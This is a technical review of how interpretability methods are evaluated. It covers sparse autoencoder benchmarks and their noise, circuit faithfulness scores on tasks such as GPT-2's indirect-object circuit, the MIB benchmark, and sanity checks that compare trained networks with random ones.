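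Larger dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. But absorption got worse for every design (only slightly for Matryoshka), and SCR fell for most. Loss recovered and automated interpretability alone would therefore have overstated the benefit of larger dictionaries.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* also reports that newer SAEs had better reconstruction but did not seem to improve probing in difficult conditions, and that SAE probes did not consistently beat simpler baselines. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites a case in which rescaling the activations before training improved sparse probing but made reconstruction worse. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a hundredfold increase in training data raised one SAE's sparse probing score from 0.756 to 0.805, but its RAVEL score fell from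 0.657 to 0.641.

So reconstruction is a poor proxy for the other metrics. That leaves open whether the other metrics are any good.

### Running the same test twice

In May 2026, Chanin, one of SAEBench's authors, audited six of its tests, including a newer version of sparse probing with 113 datasets instead of five. The audit left out unlearning and absorption, which diagnoses a specific fault. The simplest check was to run each test five times on the same SAE with different random seeds, so any difference in score was noise.

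| Metric | Average | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, five datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 features removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

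The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be before a single run of each is good evidence that one is better. This gap is about 3.93 times the standard deviation. The multiplier is √2 (because both scores are noisy) times 2.78 (the standard multiplier for 95% confidence when the standard deviation is estimated from only five runs).

For automated interpretability, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.004, or 0.016. If one SAE scores 0.839 and another scores 0.830, the gap of 0.009 is too small to tell which is better. A smaller SAE from the same family averaged 0.820, and its gap of 0.019 from the first SAE would just exceed the threshold.

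Repeating the test helps. With five runs of each SAE, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 0.006, so averages of 0.839 and 0.830 would be far enough apart. (The paper's own rounded figure works out lower, at 0.004, but that doesn't follow from the formula.)

For TPP, the threshold is nearly as large as the score. RAVEL's overall score varied much less than the two scores it averages, cause and isolation. Its standard deviation was 0.001, compared with nearly 0.02 for each of the two, so when one rose, the other must have fallen by almost the same amount. A new method that improves cause alone may therefore have made a different trade-off instead of separating the concepts better.

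### Do scores improve as an SAE trains?

An SAE should usually improve as it trains, so its scores should usually rise. Chanin trained four very different SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored them at 28 points during training. Most metrics rose, but SCR and TPP both fell when the test removed 500 features. TPP fell for all four SAEs whenever the test removed 50 or more features. SCR fell for two of the four even at its standard setting of 10 features.

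People mostly use benchmarks to choose between similar SAEs, which is harder. Chanin therefore trained four Matryoshka SAEs that differed in one setting, each with three random seeds, and measured how much of the variation in each score came from the setting, the seed, and fluctuation between checkpoints. A metric passed if the setting accounted for more than 20% of the variation, which would happen less than once in 1,000 tries if the scores were pure noise.

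Only seven of the 34 scores passed. Three measured reconstruction and one was the share of features that ever fire. The other three were the larger version of sparse probing with one feature, the same test with five features, and RAVEL's combined score. Automated interpretability did not pass, at 16%.

Even seven may be too high a count, because Chanin's calculation treats every checkpoint as independent. Checkpoints from the same training run have a lot in common, so a metric that varies between runs can pass too easily. RAVEL scores varied as much between seeds as between settings, and their rankings of the four SAEs were barely consistent across seeds (average correlation 0.20, compared with 0.67 for the two sparse probing scores). The reliable metrics also gave conflicting rankings: the reconstruction scores put the simplest setting first with every seed, while sparse probing with five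 features always ranked another setting above it.

For nine metrics, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. Chanin notes that random choices would give three different winners 38% of the time, or for about 13 metrics out of 34. The result therefore illustrates the noise but is not separate evidence for it.

### Building data with known features

A metric could be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. To test for this, researchers need SAEs whose true quality they know. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, get around the missing answer key by making artificial activations from 16,384 features of their own:

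a = Σ cᵢdᵢ + b

Each dᵢ is a feature's direction in a 768-dimensional space, cᵢ is its strength (zero if it isn't firing), and b is a constant. About 34 features fire at a time. Some fire more often than others, and many form hierarchies. For example, a "golden retriever" feature might fire only when the "dog" feature does.

After training an SAE on these activations, researchers can compare its dictionary with the true one. To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), they pair SAE features with true features and average how closely their directions match. They can also compute an F1 score, which measures how consistently the paired features fire on the same inputs. If an SAE feature fires on 100 inputs, the true feature fires on 90, and both fire on 80, F1 is 2 × 80/(100 + 90), or about 0.84.

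The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88. Probes trained on the correct labels reached 0.974, so the SAEs missed some information that was present. This is worrying because the data satisfies the main assumption behind SAEs, that every feature is a direction. Part of the difficulty is deliberate, though, because the SAEs were given only 4,096 features, fewer than the data contains, on the theory that real SAEs also have fewer features than the language model.

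Tests on the synthetic data also confirmed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which pick their features one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. When the researchers packed the true features into fewer dimensions, these SAEs' reconstruction improved while their feature recovery got worse.

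For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this data and checked whether the benchmark ranked them correctly. Sparse probing did fairly well. Its scores had correlations of 0.48 to 0.87 with the MCC, depending on the task and the number of features. But it has trouble telling good SAEs apart. With 16 features, nearly all of them scored above 0.99 on the simplest tasks, although their MCCs ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

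TPP had essentially no correlation with quality at its standard setting (−0.03). SCR's correlation was 0.65 at its standard setting but −0.64 when the test removed 500 features, so better SAEs tended to get worse scores. Even at the standard setting, SCR ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. On a variation of the data where features fired more often, SCR's correlation fell to −0.10, though that test used only five trained SAEs.

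Some of these failures occur at settings few people would use. Karvonen and colleagues had noticed that comparisons break down when SCR and TPP remove 500 features, and they focused on 20. But SCR's correlation was already negative at 50, and a metric that penalizes the correct answer is hard to defend at any setting. Chanin's advice to avoid both metrics seems right.

This weakens the case for Matryoshka SAEs somewhat, because SCR and TPP were two of the five metrics on which they did best. But they also had the best F1 and MCC on the synthetic data, where the true features are known. The synthetic data can't show how SAEs handle properties of real language models that nobody has thought to imitate. It also can't be used to test automated interpretability or RAVEL, which need real text and a real model.

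SAEBench is still in use. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) computed all of its SAE metrics with it in November.

### A stable average of unstable features

Automated interpretability scores are much less stable for individual features than for the 1,000-feature average in Chanin's audit, which looks fairly steady. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) rescored the same features with different texts, random samples of examples, models to write the descriptions, and wordings. Together, these choices affected the scores more than the design of the SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random sample accounted for 59% of the variation and the SAE design for less than 7%.

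Under most of the scoring methods, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. This is compatible with the audit because averaging reduces noise. If each feature's score had random noise of 0.13, the average of 1,000 scores would have noise of only 0.13/√1,000, or 0.004. The average can be good enough to compare two SAEs but almost no help in deciding which particular features to trust, which people need to do when they want to study or steer a model.

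(Some differences between texts are legitimate, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia. But the rankings were also unstable between two collections of ordinary web text.)

A feature may also stop firing when someone rewords the input. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and varied k, the number of features that can be active at once. They measured how often features that fire on a text still fire on a paraphrase. Raising k from 32 to 128 improved reconstruction but cut this rate from 64.5% to 49.7% for rare features. Common features were much more stable.

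The cause seems to be the cutoff between the features the SAE keeps and the ones it drops. With a larger k, more features are close to that cutoff, so a small change in wording can push a rare feature across it. A training method aimed at the cutoff raised the rate by almost 9 points. Some rare features may track the wording itself and should change with it, but that wouldn't explain why the rate depends so much on k.

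### Finding a feature and changing it

Researchers usually look for features that fire when a behaviour occurs, then try to change the behaviour by strengthening or removing those features. SAEBench's most reliable tests also mainly measure when features fire. When Chanin shuffled the decoder, so that features fired at the same times but had the wrong directions, scores for sparse probing and automated interpretability barely changed, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290.

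Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores based on firing do not, in general, determine what happens when someone changes a feature. For example, two numbers in a network might always be equal on natural text, while the output depends only on the second. The first would predict the output perfectly on that text, but changing it alone would have no effect on the output. No amount of natural text would reveal this, because the two numbers never differ there.

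Their October 2026 experiments on four language models suggest that the problem is common. In one case, Gemma-2-9B had to complete a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey. Removing the feature that a discovery method ranked first barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the one it ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403.

Gradients did much better, correctly predicting whether removing a feature would raise or lower the output in 91–97% of cases where removal had any effect, compared with 17–35% for probes. The comparison is a little unfair because a prediction of no effect counted as wrong. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no effect from removing a feature that fired only on earlier ones. These predictions are still failures for anyone choosing features to remove, but they are different from predicting the wrong direction.

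Guo and colleagues found that gradients still predicted the effect of strengthening a feature by about as much as its highest natural activation. At five times that amount, the predictions were usually off by more than half, so anyone who plans to strengthen a feature that much has to measure the effect directly.

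## How is a claimed mechanism scored?

The usual score is faithfulness, the share of a model's behaviour that remains when researchers disable everything outside the proposed mechanism. That mechanism is a circuit, a set of components and the connections between them. In a language model, the components are usually MLPs and attention heads (units that work in parallel within an attention layer). Proposing a circuit is a bigger claim than describing one feature, because it requires explaining how the parts work together. However, a circuit can be highly faithful without being a good explanation.

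### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known circuit comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). *Interpretability in the Wild* stud
ies how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple way to find it is to list the names, cross out any that appear twice, and output the one that is left.

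"Interpretability in the Wild" found that 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small seem to be involved in completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and "name mover" heads then copy "Mary" to the output. A few heads make the right answer less likely, perhaps to stop the model from being overconfident.

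The model's preference was measured by the logit difference, which is the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". Logits are the raw scores the model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. GPT-2 small's logit difference averaged 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

### Activation patching

Researchers find and test circuits mainly by activation patching, which compares two prompts. One is the original, and the other is a counterfactual with a small change, such as a swapped name, that usually changes the answer. The basic procedure has three steps:

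1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved one.
3. Measure how much the logit difference changes.

If patching a head makes the model favour "John", the head carried information that the model needed to predict "Mary". Researchers can also patch a single edge, which carries one component's output to another's input. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) puts the number of edges in GPT-2 small at roughly 32,000.

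The choice of counterfactual prompt partly determines what the test measures. If both prompts have the same grammar, an attention head that handles grammar will have nearly the same activation in each, so patching it will have little effect even if the model needs the head.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test a whole circuit, researchers patch everything outside it. Faithfulness is then:

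Faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the average logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with every component patched. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4, the empty circuit's is −1 and the candidate circuit's is 3. Faithfulness is then (3 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.8.

The score can go above 1 or below 0. If a circuit leaves out the heads that make the right answer less likely, it might do the task better than the full model, with a logit difference of 5 and a faithfulness of 1.2.

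Wang and colleagues scored their circuit by the gap between its logit difference and the full model's. The circuit fell short by 0.46, so it kept 87% of the model's logit difference. But when they disabled all the name movers in the model, the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because backup heads took over. A circuit without the backup heads could be faithful and still wrongly predict that the model fails without its name movers.

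Completeness tests for such omissions. Arora and colleagues remove the circuit from the model and apply the same formula to what remains, so the best score is 0. If the logit difference in the example is still 1 after the removal, the score is (1 + 1)/(4 + 1), or 0.4, which means that components outside the circuit can produce a substantial part of the behavior.

Wang and colleagues used a stricter version, in which they removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and checked whether the two still performed alike. The two did perform alike when the removed heads were random or all of one type. But the circuit failed the hardest test, a search for the most damaging set of heads, which produced a gap of 3.09 between the two, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

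Minimality requires every component to matter. A head passes this test if it matters once some set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads passed, though some changed the result by only about 1% of the original logit difference.

A simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that push against the answer, fell short of the model by only 0.1, which made it more faithful than the full circuit. Someone choosing between the two on faithfulness alone would have picked the simpler circuit, even though the easier completeness tests showed that it was the worse explanation.

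The full circuit did lead to a useful prediction that if the model works by spotting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should make it choose the wrong name more often. When the researchers added a sentence like "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. This is good evidence for the duplicate-detection part of the proposed mechanism, although the researchers concede that someone could have found such examples without the circuit.

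Faithfulness scores from different papers are hard to compare. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices behind each score, including how finely to divide the model, whether to patch components or edges, and whether to replace activations with zeros, averages or values from another prompt. No two published studies in its comparison made the same six choices. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, warn that changing the replacement value alone can reverse the ranking of discovery methods.

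### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fixed these choices so that methods could compete on equal terms. Their benchmark has four tasks:

- the indirect-object task
- addition and subtraction with numbers of up to two digits
- multiple-choice questions whose answer is in the prompt, such as "A box is brown. What color is a box?"
- grade-school science questions from the AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC), in an easy and a hard set

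The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The benchmark supplies a fixed counterfactual for every prompt. Researchers can develop methods on public data, but they have to upload their results for scoring on a private test set. For the indirect-object task, the private set uses names and objects that are not in the public training or test data, so a circuit that works only for certain names should score badly.

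One track is about finding circuits. A larger circuit is usually more faithful, so the benchmark measures faithfulness at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the model's edges, and computes two areas. CPR (integrated circuit performance ratio) is the area under the faithfulness curve, and higher is better. CMD (integrated circuit-model distance) is the area between the curve and 1, and 0 is best. Here is a simplified example:

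| Share of edges kept | 0% | 10% | 20% | 50% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.0 | CPR = 1.01 |
| Distance from 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | CMD = 0.15 |

Because the circuit with 50% of the edges outperforms the full model, it raises CPR but makes CMD worse. CPR is therefore suited to finding components that help with the task, while CMD is the better measure of whether a circuit explains what the model does, including its mistakes.

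Both areas give little weight to small circuits, the ones people could hope to understand. Circuits with more than half the edges make up half of the score, and those with under 1% make up a hundredth. If one method's circuits reached full faithfulness at 0.1% of the edges and another's at 1%, their CMDs would differ by less than 0.01, even though the second circuit would be ten times as large.

### Which discovery methods work?

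Patching each edge separately requires one model run per edge, which is too slow for large models. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once by multiplying the change in each activation by a gradient. EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts, as Integrated Gradients does for pixels. One version takes these points between the prompts' inputs, and the other takes them between their activations.

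The table gives CMD for some of the methods. The last column comes from a separate network that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit. It shows how often a method ranks a true edge above a false one, so guessing should score about 0.5.

| Method | Indirect object, GPT-2 (CMD) | Indirect object, Qwen (CMD) | Hard ARC, Llama (CMD) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
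| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| Patching every edge | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | 0.28 |
| EAP, average values | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, counterfactual values | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.30 |

A method would get the random score of 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing until they had half the edges and then improved steadily. The better methods score far better than that, and Mueller and colleagues rate EAP-IG with inputs best overall. Methods do better with counterfactual values than with average values, partly because the benchmark also uses counterfactual values to evaluate circuits.

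The ranking changes when the true circuit is known. EAP with average values has poor CMDs but comes second at identifying the true edges. Patching every edge has the best CMD on GPT-2 and does worse than random on the known circuit. That is only one small network and one task, but it is a reason to doubt that the lowest CMD belongs to the method that best recovers the mechanism. (Arora and colleagues report that a later method, RelP, outperformed the other attribution methods on the benchmark. In a test of grammar on Llama, about 200 MLP neurons chosen with it were almost perfectly faithful and complete.)

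*InterpBench* (2024) provides more networks with known answers: 86 small transformers (the standard design for language models), most of them built around a circuit that the researchers specified in advance. ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time as long as the output stays close to the original, identified the true circuits much better than a method that learns which parts to keep. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG was not statistically significant. Each network has one simple circuit, whereas a language model does many things at once. A method that fails on these networks is unlikely to work on a language model, but success on them is much weaker evidence that it will.

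### Swapping one variable

The benchmark's other track tests a more specific claim, that the model stores a particular quantity in a particular place. In 17 + 25, someone might propose that the model computes a "carry the one" variable. The test has four steps:

1. Write down the proposed procedure for addition, with the carry as an explicit variable.
2. In that procedure, replace the carry from 17 + 25, which is 1, with the carry from 30 + 47, which is 0. The procedure now outputs 32 instead of 42.
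3. In the model, copy the activations that supposedly store the carry from a run on 30 + 47 into a run on 17 + 25.
4. Check whether the model also outputs 32.

The score is the share of prompt pairs on which the procedure and the model agree after the swap. This is a much stricter test than checking whether a probe can read the carry from the activations, because the model has to use the stored value as the procedure specifies.

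For the carry variable, results were at chance on Gemma. On Llama, the best method averaged 54% across layers and 65% in its best layer. A low score doesn't show whether the methods missed the variable or the model lacks it, and Mueller and colleagues consider both possible.

Other variables were easier to find, such as the facts about cities that RAVEL tries to change one at a time. These are average scores on Llama:

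| What researchers swap | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole activation vector | 53% | 47% | 47% |
| Selected SAE features | 64% | 50% | 55% |
| Selected single numbers in the vector | 68% | 53% | 58% |
| Directions learned for the purpose (DAS) | 75% | 58% | 63% |

Swapping the whole vector scores about 50% because it changes every fact, and half the questions are about facts that should stay the same. Distributed alignment search (DAS) scores highest, but it is trained on the proposed variable, so its score serves more as a target for the other methods than as a fair comparison.

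SAE features did slightly worse than plain neurons on all three facts here, and clearly worse at isolating the position of a multiple-choice answer in Gemma (51% against 63%). The benchmark counts a single number in any activation vector as a neuron. The SAEs were publicly available, general-purpose ones, so SAEs trained for these tasks might do better. Still, the result counts against SAEs, because they are meant to provide better units than neurons.

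### The 2025 shared task

A competition at the BlackboxNLP workshop used the benchmark to look for improvements. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, describe three approaches to finding circuits:

- One team averaged the scores of several methods. On GPT-2's indirect-object task, this raised CPR from 1.85 for EAP-IG with inputs to 2.43.
- Another team dropped edges that helped on some samples of the training data and hurt on others, and chose the rest with an exact optimisation method. Its CMD was within 0.03 of the best existing method's in eight of nine tests, but on Llama's multiple-choice task it was 0.45, compared with 0.09 for EAP.
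- A third team scored whole paths from input to output. Its CMD was 0.02 on GPT-2 but 0.57 on Qwen.

Arad and colleagues conclude that there is no clear winner. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), the averaging team's paper, says that it is unclear how well the approach would work on other models or benchmarks. A circuit that matched the model at every size would have a CPR of 1, so 2.43 means the circuits greatly exaggerate the behaviour. This exaggeration is useful for finding the components that favour the right answer, but it doesn't make the circuits a better account of GPT-2.

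On the other track, one team added a non-linear step to DAS, which raised its scores on the three RAVEL facts to 84%, 70% and 72%. A version tested on the carry did no better than DAS. Arad and colleagues caution that a flexible enough method can find almost any variable, even one the model doesn't have. They want more controls before anyone treats the new scores as discoveries about the model.

### One circuit, two mechanisms

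A faithful circuit can also combine largely unrelated mechanisms. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, mixed addition problems with an "entity binding" task, in which a model has to remember which object is in which box. They ran EAP-IG on Llama as if the mixture were one task and kept 5% of the edges.

| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
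|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Neither of the two separate circuits works for the other's task, but the mixed circuit works for both. Its score doesn't show that it contains two mechanisms. Nearly all of its edges (98%) also appear in at least one of the separate circuits.

The same thing could happen within an ordinary task. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of each task, for example with three people instead of two, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant was faithful on another. Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 passed in both directions, 86 passed in one and seven in neither. Entity binding supplied 101 of the pairs, so these totals mostly reflect that task. All nine pairs from a task about completing repeated sequences passed in both directions.

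A circuit should also be specific to its task. Researchers often check this by comparing it with random edges. When Khadka replaced circuits with random ones of the same size, the behaviour disappeared. But this test is easy to pass, and *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) used a harder one, comparing each task's circuit with the circuits for other tasks. With EAP-IG, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which seem to be necessary for every task.

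Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific but varied from one example to the next. In the median case, neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only 3.9% of each example's circuit.

The choice of discovery method affected the circuit even more than the task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an overlap (IoU) of 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Neither method is necessarily wrong, since different circuits can preserve the same behaviour, but it is hard to call either result "the" circuit.

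### When the score prefers the worse circuit

If faithfulness at least ranked circuits correctly, better search methods would eventually find good ones. Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), using four tasks with circuits that people had already worked out by hand. They ran four discovery methods 30 times per task and compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. For each pair, they checked whether the more faithful circuit also better reproduced the model's answers on new prompts.

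| Discovery method | Faithfulness preferred the worse circuit | Average loss when it did | With zeros as replacement values | Average loss with zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 44.1% | 4.1 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 37.6% | 1.4 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 39.9% | 1.4 points |
| Edge-SP (learns which edges to keep) | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 42.9% | 11.8 points |

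The first pair of columns uses activations from other prompts as replacements, and its error rates run from 13.2% to 24.4%. Random guessing would be wrong up to half the time, so faithfulness is informative, but it is a mediocre guide to which of two similar circuits is better. When the replacements are zeros, it is barely useful for this comparison. In one of the artificial networks, where the true circuit is known, an altered circuit scored higher than the true one in 72% of comparisons using zeros, and these higher-scoring circuits matched the model's answers 61 points less often on average.

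Geng and colleagues attribute this to context distortion. When researchers replace everything outside a circuit, the components inside it receive unfamiliar inputs. A circuit can then score well because it is robust to the replacements. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the model's normal signals outside the circuits, which reversed the ranking in 96 pairs. The search could make up to 50 attempts per pair and needed only one to succeed, so the 96 reversals are weaker evidence than they seem, but the same restoration also had to work on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of signals was enough.

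The study's reference measure rests on some debatable assumptions. It is based on how often a circuit's answer matches the model's answer (or, on one task, is correct) when activations from other prompts replace everything outside the circuit. Geng and colleagues criticise this same kind of intervention, so the reference measure may be distorted too. It also depends only on the final answer, while the study's main faithfulness score compares all the output probabilities. Some of the "misrankings" may therefore involve circuits that match the probabilities better overall but get a few prompts wrong where the top answers are almost equally likely. And as Geng and colleagues acknowledge, a circuit can reproduce the model's answers without using the model's mechanism.

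Most of the losses in the first pair of columns are also small. Each circuit had 100 test prompts, each run with three sets of replacement activations, so a loss of one or two points is only three to six answers out of 300. Some of these differences are probably due to chance. The large losses with zeros are less likely to be. Researchers should stop using zeros to choose between circuits, and should treat small differences in faithfulness as ties.

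### Do two networks share a circuit?

Comparisons between circuits can be even more fragile. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained networks to predict the next step of short logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary network and one with 75% of its weights fixed at zero, taking the ten attention heads with the most connections in each circuit. The overlap between the two lists was 0.666, which looks like strong evidence that the networks share a mechanism.

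However, many heads were tied, and the software broke ties by taking the first head in its numbering, so it tended to pick the same heads in both networks. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, leaving the circuits unchanged, the overlap fell to 0.028. Comparing groups of connections instead of heads gave an overlap of 0.163, about the same as the 0.155 expected by chance.

A high overlap needs a baseline even when it doesn't depend on ties. Extracting a circuit twice from the same network gave an overlap of 0.78 to 0.80, but in the sparse network, random selections of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu recommend reporting the tie-breaking rule, a random baseline, and exactly which circuit was extracted and how.

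Some of their claims about circuits did hold up. Circuits for proofs that combine several rules contained components missing from the circuits for the individual rules. If those components combine the rules, removing them should lower accuracy only on the combined proofs. In the sparse network, removing them cut accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5% or higher.

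## What shows that a score tracks understanding?

A metric should pass two tests. Its scores should be clearly lower when there is nothing to find, as in a network with random weights. And people who study a high-scoring explanation should get better at predicting what the network does. Several of the most widely used metrics fail at least one of these tests.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested attribution methods by replacing a trained image network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back towards the input, and computing a new heatmap after each step. A network with random weights can't recognise a bird, so its heatmap for a photograph of a bird should look different from the trained network's.

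Randomising the network's layers changed the heatmaps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. The heatmaps from Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Guided Backprop with Grad-CAM, stayed the same however many layers were randomised. They look much like the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network.

With Integrated Gradients, the shape of the bird was still visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores were scrambled almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, so the photograph remains visible even when the gradients are meaningless.

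Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels of over 95% of their training images but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit. If an explanation of a CT scan looks the same whether the network was trained on real or shuffled diagnoses, it cannot be explaining the diagnosis.

Researchers still use the weight test, for example on a vision transformer in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). It exposes bad methods well, but passing it proves little, because a method that turned the weights into meaningless noise would also pass. Plain gradients pass too, even though they did no better than randomly chosen pixels when Hooker and colleagues retrained their networks.

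### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAE scores also do poorly on this check. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some of these versions were entirely random, while others kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token as it enters the model. As a control, they took the trained model and replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise, so that "cat" had a different embedding every time it appeared.

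For each SAE, a language model described 100 randomly chosen features. A judge model then read each description next to passages with some tokens highlighted, and decided whether the feature fired on those tokens. On the largest model studied, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were often similar too. On the smallest model, the random versions scored lower, but the gap was narrower in larger models.

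The descriptions of the random models' features may well have been correct. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activation, so an SAE can find a feature that fires on "cat", and a judge can confirm that it does. A high score is therefore evidence that a feature is easy to describe, but not that the model learned it.

Heap and colleagues did find a difference between the trained and random models with a simple extra measurement of how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract things. In the random models, features kept firing on one or a few tokens.

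The researchers suggest two reasons for the similar scores. One is that text is already sparse, since most concepts appear in few passages, and random layers preserve this. If an activation is the sum of a few feature directions, multiplying it by a random matrix changes the directions, but the result is still a sum of a few feature directions. The other is that random layers make activations look sparse whatever the input. When the researchers passed artificial sparse data and noise through a small random network, SAEs could represent the two outputs almost equally sparsely. The researchers leave open which reason matters more.

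Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE. They made three kinds of baseline:

- a frozen decoder, in which each feature's direction stays at a random value
- a frozen encoder, in which the weights that decide when each feature fires stay random
- a "soft-frozen" decoder, in which directions can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points (1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular)

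Their main result is that the baselines match ordinary SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for RAVEL. This makes the metrics look worse than they are, because the closest matches on interpretability and RAVEL come from the soft-frozen decoder, which can still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a new component 0.6 times its own length, whereas two random directions in a space of this size typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

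The fully frozen baselines did worse. Freezing the decoder cut the RAVEL score from about 0.73 to around 0.60, and with a frozen encoder only about 30% of features scored above 0.7 for interpretability. Sparse probing was the worst at distinguishing trained SAEs from the baselines. It depends on when features fire, so the relevant baseline is the frozen encoder, which scored 0.65, compared with 0.70 for a trained SAE and 0.50 for guessing. The margin over guessing with random features was therefore three-quarters of the trained SAE's. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match a concept by chance.

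They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features. Three of the four SAE designs they tested recovered only 7–9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and analysed the data in the usual way. Places in the salmon's brain appeared to respond because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If a scan covers 10,000 places and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 500 will seem active.

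*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that interpretability has the same problem. An explanation is an estimate from a limited sample of a network's behaviour, so besides error bars it needs a test against rival hypotheses. The simplest rival is that the same method would have found an equally good explanation in a random network. To test it, researchers run the whole method on the trained network and on B random ones, then calculate:

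p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

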